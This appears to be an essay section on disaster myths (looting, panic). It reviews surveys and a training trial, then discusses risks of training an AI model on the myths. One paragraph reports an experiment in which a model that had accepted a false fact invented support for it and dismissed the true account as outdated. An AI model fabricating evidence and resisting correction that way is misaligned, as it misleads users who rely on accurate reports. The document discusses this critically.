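*Differences in opinions on disaster myths between first-year and sixth-year medical students* (2009) compared 191 first-year students with 232 sixth-year students at a Turkish university. The sixth-year students did better on only 7 of 22 myths. On 17 of the 22, fewer than 60 percent of each group answered correctly. Both groups named television as their main source of knowledge about disasters. But the survey evaluated a general medical curriculum, so the results do not show that a course aimed at the myths would fail.

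In the Israeli survey, 65 percent of people with disaster training in the previous five years agreed strongly with at least 13 of the 19 misconceptions, compared with 60 percent of those without it. Most of the trained people were first responders, who differ from the public in other ways, so the gap does not show that training made their beliefs less accurate. In the British survey, having been in an emergency made no measurable difference among the 183 people who reported whether they had.

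An older American survey found the opposite. In *Local Offices of Emergency Preparedness (LEMA) Belief in Disaster Mythology* (Fischer and Drain, 1993), local emergency managers with more education, training and experience had more accurate beliefs about how people behave in disasters. Even so, the managers averaged only 65 percent on a test of disaster knowledge. The training may have made their beliefs more accurate, or managers already interested in the research may have sought more training.

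A randomized trial can separate these explanations. The nearest example is a trial with 74 nursing students in Turkey, described in the review *Effective Educational Programs for Disaster Preparedness and Management*. One group took 15 sessions over eight weeks, including drills, computer games and film analysis. Their disaster literacy and beliefs about preparedness improved significantly compared with the control group. The trial shows that a course can change some beliefs about disasters, but it did not test whether the students stopped expecting panic.

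Alkalai Tavori and Adini suggest that responders keep mistaken beliefs despite experience partly because they rarely get immediate feedback on their judgments. A developer can give a model feedback more easily, by scoring thousands of its forecasts in a day. But so few disasters have been measured well that the model might memorize the answers without learning what makes looting more likely.

### Overcorrection

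A model trained to reject the myths could end up assuring users that disorder never happens. Suppose a pharmacist asks whether to spend $500 on a guard for the night after a hurricane. Looters would take $20,000 worth of stock and a guard would stop them, so the guard is worth hiring if the chance of looting is above 2.5 percent. In many storms the chance may be lower than that. But if food has run out, the police have gone and the chance is 10 percent, a pharmacist who hires nobody because the model said looting is a myth loses $2,000 on average.

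Other corrections could lead to similar mistakes. A model that has learned only that crowds don't panic might wrongly reassure a concert organizer about a packed entrance, where people can die in a crush without anyone panicking. One that has learned that crime falls after disasters might overlook violence in the home. A safer correction would teach the exceptions along with the rule, including the conditions that make widespread looting a realistic possibility.

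A model trained to hold a belief too firmly could also stop responding to evidence. In one of Sutradhar and Roger's examples, a model that had accepted a false fact made up support for it and dismissed the true account as outdated. A model that believed as firmly that looting is rare might dismiss an accurate police report as another disaster myth. Sutradhar and Roger counted resistance to objections as a success in their experiment, but in this case it would be a fault.

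A tester can check whether a model adjusts its forecast according to the strength of new evidence by adding news partway through. Suppose the model first predicts that looters will hit 3 percent of a town's shops. The forecast should rise sharply if the model is then told that police have confirmed break-ins at 12 of the 40 shops on the main street, but it should barely move if the model is given only an anonymous post about gangs on their way to the town.
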